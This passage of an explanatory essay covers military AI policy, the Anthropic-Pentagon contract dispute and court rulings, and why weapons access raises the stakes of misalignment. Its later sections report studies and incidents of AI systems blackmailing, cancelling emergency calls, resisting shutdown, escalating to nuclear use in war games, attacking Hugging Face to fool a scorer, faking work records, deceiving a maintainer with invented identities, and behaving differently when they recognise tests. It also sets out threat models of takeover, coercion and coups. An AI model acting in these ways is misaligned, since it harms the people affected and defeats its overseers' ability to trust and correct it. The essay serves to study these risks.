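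These answers come from only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. The department's ethical principles are in a 2021 memo, which has less authority than a directive. But Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to follow those principles and the department's plan for responsible AI, so a shortage of people who understand them also weakens the directive.

### The push for more autonomy

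American policy is moving towards faster adoption of military AI. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI-first" force and told officials to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Since April, American targeting doctrine, which guides how staffs find targets and assign weapons to them, has anticipated AI that initiates actions itself. Doctrine describes how the military expects to fight, so this is evidence of what it intends, not evidence that such a system is already in service.

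In June, President Trump told the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). His memorandum also ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September. It is unclear whether a revised version is in force, so some of the 2023 requirements may have changed. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in July for updating the definitions rather than starting again, and noted that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. The definitions matter because they determine which weapons need senior approval.

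On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply drones and robots for the whole military. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a nominee for commander. The command should have a first working capability by 1 October 2027.

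Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the officials who wrote the memo said that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. The command would put more unmanned weapons into service, though many of them could still have remote pilots rather than operate autonomously. The revised directive will be a better guide to the future role of AI than the command's name.

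### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over whether a general AI model should control weapons reached the courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic had supplied the Pentagon with Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. The contract allowed intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

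In late 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace the limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. It kept the limit on weapons because it thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

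Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He called their concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Trump announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic more than an hour before the deadline. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws that let the government exclude suppliers who could expose its systems to sabotage or manipulation.

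The Pentagon's argument is stronger than its ban on Anthropic suggests. A commander who relies on an AI model needs to know that it won't refuse during a battle. The government argued in court that Anthropic's restrictions created uncertainty about how the military could use Claude and could disable military systems during operations. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* reports that the government also said it acted because Anthropic refused the contract terms, not because of the company's opinions.

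Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The government had by then dropped its main claim, that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after delivering it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after blacklisting it, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

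On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority quoted with sympathy the Pentagon's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why the results differ. The appeals court didn't dispute that Anthropic had acted without bad motives, but held that this law, unlike the one in the California case, doesn't require them. It was enough that the Pentagon could reasonably see a risk. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malice.

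The majority relied partly on thin evidence, including Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one government agency. This seems to be a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that if the ability to manipulate a product is enough to make its supplier a risk, a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying could also be one.

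Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, reported in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, that the ruling had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. On 20 November, before the court had decided, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. One designation is still blocked, but The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep complying with the other, which remains in force.

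Neither court decided whether Claude is fit to control weapons. The Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse a lawful order, and Anthropic feared that it would attack the wrong people. Either failure would come from behaviour Claude learned in training, so removing a clause from a contract would not prevent it.

### China, Russia and Britain

At the 2018 Geneva talks on a possible treaty, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. Among other features, a weapon had to be impossible to stop once started, attack indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. This excludes the Harpy and any weapon with an off switch. China can therefore support the ban and still develop the systems that most people have in mind.

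Russia opposes a new treaty and argues that the existing laws of war are enough. It accepts that people should keep control over weapons, but wants each state to decide how. Britain said in its 2022 defence AI policy that it opposes weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life. Neither this phrase nor the American one about appropriate human judgment requires a person to approve each attack.

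### Nuclear weapons

Governments are much more definite about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no comparable public promise. Later governments can change these policies.

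Software has long been part of nuclear warning systems. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, radars track the missile, and computers combine the signals and estimate where it will land. Officers then judge whether the attack is real. In the United States, only the president can order a launch, and crews must check that the order is authentic before they launch. American commanders want AI to sort sensor data faster and to help the president's advisers compare options, but they say it must not make the decision. Researchers have let language models command nuclear forces in simulated war games, but no government says it has let them command real ones.

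A Soviet system called Perimeter, which Russia is thought to have kept, came closer to automatic launch than anything the United States is known to have built. Once leaders had activated it in a crisis, it would look for signs of nuclear explosions. If it found them and couldn't reach the high command, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a bunker. By most accounts, a launch still required those officers to act.

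Human judgment helps most when the person knows something the software doesn't. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov could doubt the warning because it was crude and he knew the system was new. A fluent AI summary of the evidence, with a confidence score, might have been right more often than the Soviet software, but he would have had less reason to doubt it when it was wrong. A president with perhaps ten minutes to decide would have little chance to check the evidence behind such a summary. The American promise to keep people in the loop when informing the decision, as well as when making it, therefore covers an important gap in the agreement between Biden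 and Xi.

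## Why would access to weapons raise the stakes of misalignment?

A misaligned AI system without weapons has to obtain some before it can use force, or find people who will use theirs for it. Either takes several steps, and people may notice any of them. If a plan needs four steps that each work half the time, it succeeds one time in 16, and each failure may give people a warning. If an armed force connects the system to its drones and missiles, the system can skip these steps.

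How much access to weapons raises the stakes depends on what the system could do without them. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that classic arguments for catastrophe rely heavily on the assumption that a misaligned AI could take over very easily, by many different paths. Access to weapons would add little to the power of such a system. A system that could not take over so easily would have to weigh the possible gain from trying against the risk of failure. Suppose it values seizing control at 100, trying and failing at 0, and carrying on with its job at 60. Trying is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%. If access to weapons raised that chance from 10% to 70%, a system that had behaved well for years would have a reason to try to seize control, although its aims had not changed.

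This reasoning applies only to systems that plan far ahead and compare such options. Most access to weapons would also be far from enough to control a country. For example, a misaligned system commanding a drone squadron could kill many people but couldn't govern a population afterwards.

### People who can refuse an order

People in armed forces sometimes refuse orders. Suppose a wrongful order must pass through three people who decide independently, and each would stop it nine times in ten. It gets past all three with probability $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand. If software replaces two of them and passes on whatever it receives, the order gets through one time in ten, a hundred times as often, even though one person can still stop it.

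Requiring one more person's consent to use a weapon can matter a great deal. By the usual account, during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at the American ships harassing him, and the political officer agreed. On the flotilla's other submarines, the consent of those two officers would have been enough. But Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, happened to be aboard this one, so the captain needed his consent too, and Arkhipov refused.

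Real checks are less independent than the three people in the calculation. Officers who read the same false report may all believe it. They have had the same training, in an institution that promotes people who follow orders, and each may relax because others are also checking. Suppose each person alone still lets through one wrongful order in ten, but half of those failures have a shared cause that fools everyone at once. The chance that all three let the order through is then

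$$0.05 + 0.95\left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^3 \approx 0.05,$$

or about one in twenty. Three people are only twice as good as one, and adding a hundred more would barely help.

So when people all see the same evidence, the first calculation overstates what an army loses by removing them. But AI can also cause people to fail together without removing anybody. If one planning agent writes the briefing that all three officers read, its mistakes reach all of them. DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop*, an article on the US Defense Department's use of AI, that what matters is how much control people keep over a process, wherever they stand in it.

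Software could refuse orders too. People have obeyed many wrongful orders, and it might be possible to train a model to refuse them more reliably. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, ask whether military AI can leave room for the kind of disobedience that helped avoid nuclear war. But a model's refusals come from the same training that may have given it a faulty goal, so they are least reliable when the model is misaligned. Commanders also don't want a weapon that might refuse a lawful order, which was the Pentagon's complaint about Claude.

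### Harm before anyone can intervene

The harm from a mistaken attack depends on how many weapons are attacking, how fast each one attacks, and how long people take to notice and stop them. If 200 drones each attack once every ten minutes, and their commanders need 15 minutes to stop them, the drones will make 300 attacks. One soldier firing at the wrong people also does terrible harm, but he has only one rifle and other soldiers can see what he is doing.

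Speed can be more dangerous when two automated forces fight each other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another's sales. In May 2010, one such crash wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. Prices soon recovered, but deaths from missile strikes could not be reversed. Stock exchanges can also halt trading for everyone, while nobody has the authority to halt both sides of a war.

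*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes how a war could escalate through automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond, without any AI deciding to start it. This could happen even if none of the systems were misaligned. But a misaligned system might also exploit the confusion, or keep fighting while its commanders tried to work out which side's software had made the mistake.

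The history of missile warnings gives an idea of how often a pause helps. According to figures cited in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026), NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks from the air, held more than 20,000 first-stage conferences about possible missile attacks between 1977 and 1985 and took 1,152 to a second stage. None of the warnings turned out to be an attack on North America. A program that judged these events correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000 would still have been wrong about twice.

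Weapons that react faster than people can save lives. The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships, can fire at incoming missiles by itself, and its operators switch this on when there are too many for people to handle. If sailors had to consider each missile first, they would probably be killed. But the Phalanx only reaches targets near its own ship, so its mistakes stay fairly local. Speed is more dangerous in weapons that can attack far away, because a mistake may start or widen a war.

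### The same flaw in every copy

Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, and each has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target on a given day. If their errors are independent, about ten drones will attack the wrong target each day, and rarely more than 20. If every drone runs the same model and the errors come from one shared flaw, all 1,000 will attack the wrong target on about one day in 100, and none will on the rest. The average is the same, but the army could go for months without learning that it had a problem.

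Faults in ordinary software have already disrupted weapons. In February 2007, a software fault caused several computer failures in six American F-22 fighters as they crossed the International Date Line on their way from Hawaii to Japan. The fighters followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii, and engineers fixed the fault within about two days.

The F-22 case also shows the advantage of identical copies, since the same repair worked on every aircraft. An army can't correct the judgment of 1,000 soldiers so quickly. But engineers have to find the flaw first, and in war an enemy will be looking for it too. An enemy who finds a pattern that makes one drone misidentify its target can use it against every identical drone.

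Every copy of a misaligned model would also have the same faulty aim. Soldiers who want to mutiny have to find others who agree, and anyone they approach might report them. Copies of a model wouldn't have to recruit one another, and might all do the same thing in the same situation without communicating. A copy assigned to monitor another might also approve what it did.

### The leverage of a threat

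A system can benefit from weapons without firing them. If people believe it would respond to a shutdown by attacking, they have a reason to leave it running and perhaps to give in to smaller demands. It could also threaten to stop defending people. A country under missile attack can't easily switch off the system that runs its air defences, even if officers suspect something is wrong with it.

States already threaten one another in this way. Dubber and Lazar (2025) write in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that many states use hacking to attack or threaten services such as electricity, because disrupting civilian life is a powerful means of coercion.

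Making a threat would expose a misaligned system, however, and settle much of the disagreement about whether it was dangerous. A threat also has to be believable, and a system that needs the power grid to keep running can't easily persuade people that it would destroy the grid. Threats would therefore probably work best over a short period and against divided opponents, for example when a government has to choose between giving in and losing its air defences that night.

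### Small wars and loss of control

Most research on AI and war deals with conflict between great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, in their August 2026 paper, instead look at civil wars, proxy wars, conflicts involving armed groups, and wars in which at least one side isn't a great power. There were 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since the records they use began in 1946. They ask whether these wars increase the danger of great power war, catastrophic terrorism and loss of control over AI. For loss of control, they propose three hypotheses:

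| Hypothesis | Why it might be true | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| War makes people likelier to deploy misaligned systems | Delay is costly in war, and alignment work may take time or reduce performance | Commanders may prefer predictable systems, and safety may turn out to be cheap |
| War makes people likelier to give these systems risky access | Officials are scarce, so AI replaces them in intelligence, coordination and decisions | AI may help the remaining officials to supervise, and may even strengthen weak governments |
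| War makes misalignment harder to detect and correct | Early decisions are hard to reverse, and many AI systems and people interact | Satellite images and AI analysis may make war zones easier to observe |

A misaligned AI system that controls weapons may be hard to detect or stop. Suppose a system that assigns drones in a civil war begins to choose targets its commanders didn't intend. Outside monitors may never hear about it. If they do, they may not be able to tell whether the AI, an enemy hacker or a brutal commander was responsible. Even if they are sure, there may be nobody with both the authority and the physical access to shut the system down.

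Kempkey and colleagues call loss of control the most speculative part of their work, acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of how war affects it, and don't quantify it. By contrast, they judge that more of these wars would be "likely or probable" to increase the expected harm from terrorism. Their argument about loss of control also requires smaller states or armed groups to obtain AI capable enough to be dangerous, and they don't forecast when that might happen. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, but this rapid change doesn't show that a militia could soon run a leading model.

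The American war with Iran, which fits the definition because Iran isn't a great power, gives some support to the hypothesis about deployment. The Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic as a security risk but kept using Claude in that war, so military need evidently outweighed the Pentagon's stated doubts. But those doubts were about the supplier, and nobody had shown that Claude was misaligned. This is therefore only weak evidence that an army would knowingly deploy a misaligned model.

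### Cyber weapons are harder to recall

Dubber and Lazar think researchers have paid too little attention to military AI agents that plan and carry out hacking operations by themselves. A physical weapon needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so they describe a single rogue weapon as "more like an industrial accident" than a catastrophe. Software needs none of these, and an agent that had copied itself to machines in many countries would survive the loss of any one machine. Defenders would have to find every copy, and could never be sure they had.

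Some states may also want an agent that is hard to switch off. Dubber and Lazar suggest that small countries without nuclear weapons might build one to retaliate automatically if an enemy killed their leaders or cut them off from the internet. It would have to keep working after losing contact with its commanders, so a government that changed its mind might have trouble stopping it.

Much simpler programs have already spread out of control. In 2017, two self-copying programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion in damage worldwide. Neither could adapt to what it encountered. Western governments blame NotPetya on the Russian military, which apparently intended it for Ukraine, but it also damaged companies elsewhere, including some in Russia. WannaCry was easier to stop because a researcher found that it would shut itself down if a particular web address existed, and he registered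 that address.

A capable AI agent would be far larger than these programs, which should make it easier to find. Dubber and Lazar reply that companies have failed to notice thefts of hundreds of gigabytes of data. But hiding a theft seems easier than hiding a large model that runs for months on expensive chips, since the owner pays for the electricity and wants to use the chips. Dubber and Lazar also accept that a model spread across distant machines would run slowly, and they expect that engineers will need a few years to fix this. For now, smaller and less capable agents seem more likely to escape recall than the leading models.

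In 2025, Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. Specialised AI tools could already carry out most stages of an attack, but they were weakest at deciding what to do after breaking in. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests that AI systems have since become better at this.

### People who want to seize power

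The same access to weapons that would help a misaligned system would also help a person who wants to seize power. In the past, such a person needed soldiers. When Soviet hardliners tried to take over in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let someone seize power without needing many people's support. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone. The head of an AI project could secretly train robots to be loyal to him, pass the army's security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few officials could keep the best systems to themselves and use them for planning, hacking and designing weapons until nobody could resist.

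In all these cases the system does what the person controlling it intends, so better alignment with that person's wishes would make the coup easier. A model that refuses illegal orders from anyone, including its owner, would offer some protection, but it would be harder to correct if it was wrong about what is illegal.

A person who uses AI to seize power may also lose control of it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotter has to trust AI systems to seize power and can't easily use people to control those systems at the same time. A more hopeful argument in the same discussion is that if AI systems took over a country on someone's orders and then handed power to him, this would be evidence that they were aligned with him. That may be true, but he would only get this evidence after the takeover.

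### The case that weapons change little

A misaligned system that took over an army's drones would probably struggle to fight a long war against people, because most weapons need people to load, fuel and repair them. A Reaper drone has to land, and a small attack drone flies for minutes and destroys itself when it hits. The system could use whatever was already fuelled and armed, but the crews could then stop working. A single attack might still do enormous harm before the crews understood what had happened, and they might go on loading weapons if the orders looked genuine. Armies also have good reasons to automate this work, because enemies attack supply convoys.

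Armed forces also test weapons more strictly than companies test chatbots. American rules call for realistic trials against opponents who adapt, which would probably expose a weapon that often misbehaved. Rare failures are much harder to rule out. If a weapon fails with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 attacks, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, in warlike conditions.

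Even that many trials might prove little if the agent can recognise a test. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* warns that a misaligned agent could learn to deceive the people evaluating it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) says that rules for autonomous weapons mostly assume programs that don't adapt. Testing before purchase matters more because an army can do less afterwards. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that once a system is in use, "the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed".

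The sceptics' case is strongest for nuclear weapons, because governments keep launch decisions with people and, as Dubber and Lazar note, physical controls can limit the harm. A misaligned system is therefore much less likely to start a nuclear war directly. It could still cause one by giving leaders bad advice or by widening a conventional war until a nuclear-armed state felt threatened.

Finally, most of the AI in weapons is too narrow to have aims of its own. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes a missile that switches on its sensor after launch, finds a radar and destroys it, even if the radar is on the roof of a hospital. For weapons like this, "misalignment" means little more than error, and the usual testing and design methods are the right way to deal with it.

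The exceptions are general models that help plan attacks. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, cites press reports that Claude assessed intelligence and planned strikes within the Maven Smart System, the US military's planning software.

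## How have AI systems behaved when given dangerous access?

Armed forces publish very little about how general-purpose models behave when helping to plan attacks. Most of what outsiders know comes from experiments in which researchers have put models in charge of imaginary countries, given them the chance to harm imaginary people, and told them to break into test networks. In 2026, activity from several of the network tests reached the real internet.

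### War games

Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models act for countries in simplified conflicts, and several tended to escalate. Those models are long out of date. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower in a crisis with a rival. Every pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

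In each turn, each model wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of its rival's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw a verbal description of each, with no number showing how extreme it was. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more aggressive one, to imitate an accident or a misunderstood order, and notified only the model whose action it had changed.

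In 95% of the games, both sides threatened or displayed their nuclear weapons. The table shows how often each model went further. A game between two copies of the same model counts twice for that model, so each model appears 14 times and a single case is 7%.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
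| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are smaller ones for the battlefield, while a strategic strike hits the enemy's homeland. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because simulated accidents escalated moves that were already extreme. Only Gemini chose all-out war, which it did once, by the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike. After a nuclear move, the opponent stepped down only 25% of the time. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to surrender, but none ever did, even when losing.

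GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one test may be aggressive in another, so testers should vary the time pressure. He acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from the rest of the scenario.

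Launching missiles in a game doesn't show that a model would launch real ones, since people who play strategy games do it all the time. Payne's instructions also encouraged conflict. For instance, they described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so some of Gemini's erratic play may have been role-play. In several scenarios, a leader who backed down would lose allies or a chance that would not come again. The high rates of nuclear use are therefore poor predictors of what a model would do if it commanded real weapons.

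The objection is weaker when a model only gives advice. An officer who asks a planning agent for options also describes a crisis, assigns a role and often sets a deadline, and the model has little other information. If the wording of a scenario can make a cautious model aggressive, the wording of the officer's request can make its advice aggressive too.

Wording can also make a model less likely to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier war game that substantially reduced escalation. Careful wording could help armies in the same way, but they would have to know which wording matters before a crisis starts. Payne has put his code and results online, so other researchers can test whether his findings hold under similar changes.

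### A threat to one person

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which 16 leading models from several companies were given ordinary office jobs, such as handling a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Most of the models cancelled the call in at least some runs.

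These situations were very artificial. The researchers put the crucial facts in a handful of emails and closed off most harmless options to see what a model would do when only harm would serve its goal. Anthropic said it knew of no model behaving this way in real use. Still, role-playing doesn't seem to explain all of this behavior. When Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, it chose blackmail 55.1% of the time, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that this was a test. Explicit instructions not to endanger people or exploit personal information only cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

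Later Claude models did much better. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, hardly ever chose the harmful actions. But its output also mentioned more often that it seemed to be in a test, and when researchers weakened the internal signals linked to that recognition, some of the bad behaviour returned. So the improvement was probably partly real and partly a result of the model recognising tests. Other researchers have reported experiments in which some models, in order to finish a task, interfered with an attempt to shut them down.

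### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each task gave the agent a program and a weakness in it, and required the agent to attack the program only through that weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once with reduced safeguards, and some had enough budget to run for days.

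Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They found that about 1,200 agents had set up and used an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

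The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about a scorer they expected to check their work, so that they could fool it. Early explanations, such as Fortune's (2026) report in July that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark, were too simple. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. But the agents wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any answer they had obtained by a forbidden route, and they acted on this belief. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

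The agents were surprisingly well organised. One inherited notes from an earlier agent with the same task, divided the research into projects and assigned them to others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. Others looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

These agents recruited one another, although the last section argued that copies of one model could act together without doing so. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they thought the group's research would be useful and generally tended to help their "peers". In one case, an agent decided that the plan was malicious and stayed out.

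At least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their own work, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked entries. All the fakes they found were small, obvious trial attempts. Agents that explained why they wanted to alter records always said it was to trick the automated scorer, never to hide from people. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims but much less so about the records, because people rely on the same records as the scorer.

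Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then most of them had stopped, probably because something outside the group had ended their runs.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these findings. OpenAI set the period under investigation, agreed the seven questions with the investigators and could remove confidential information, although Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the cuts they flag, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigators couldn't run the internal model. The records were also far too long for three people to read, so they relied on AI to oversee AI, as Lermen worried people would need to. They used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, which made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could in principle have lied.

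### Tests that reached real people

Later that month something similar happened to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in which seven models tried to break into a simulated network, over 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

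The 43 runs weren't independent, so the nine failures don't imply a failure rate of about one in five. A single agent took most of the actions in one long effort. It left public messages for other agents working on the same problem, and later agents found the messages and reused the accounts it had created.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real harm from any of the attempts. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

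AISI accepts some of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Yet agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI also hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people, because it thought models with alignment training didn't need to be told. OpenAI, in its account of the two GPT-5.6 Sol actions, also points out that nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. AISI can't yet tell when, or whether, the agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real.

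This uncertainty matters even more in the incidents Anthropic disclosed at the end of July, in which its models gained access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to Anthropic, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the open internet. An agent that attacks a real company because it was told the company was imaginary may be doing what it was asked. The Hugging Face agents are much stronger evidence of misalignment, because they wrote that they were outside their task and carried on. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation, which may show how far the false instructions explain what Claude did.

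### Newer models under test

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reported in July 2026 that every model AISI had tested on its hacking tasks sometimes tried to cheat by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

Before OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether it would carry out a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people will later install, without being asked. This time the whole internet in the test was simulated, and AISI again switched off the filters against hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. Astra also created fake identities and used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that were correct.

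*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) notes that the true rates could be higher, because some runs used up their budget before the agent got beyond the early stages. GPT-5.5's result also comes from fewer runs. AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The 29.2% could overstate the danger if Astra was more willing to attack because it thought nothing was real, or understate it if Astra behaved better because it suspected a safety test.

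Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written that the reply was probably automatic. A tired military officer who approves every request would be giving much the same answer. AISI also rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets outside that list.

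In realistic browsing and office tasks, however, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, destroy data or get around controls. Both results can be true because an office assistant rarely meets a task that seems impossible without breaking the rules, whereas a hacking test is full of obstacles that the agent is supposed to overcome. Good behaviour in office tasks is therefore weak evidence of how a system will behave when its job is to attack things. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish that a system is reliable across settings.

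AI models have become better hackers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December result in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research systems of a well-defended simulated company in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The models stayed within the scope AISI had set. The network had no human defenders, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the agents in the July incidents were mostly less capable than these, and the open-source maintainer who caught one of them might not catch a more capable one.

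### Whose aims were these?

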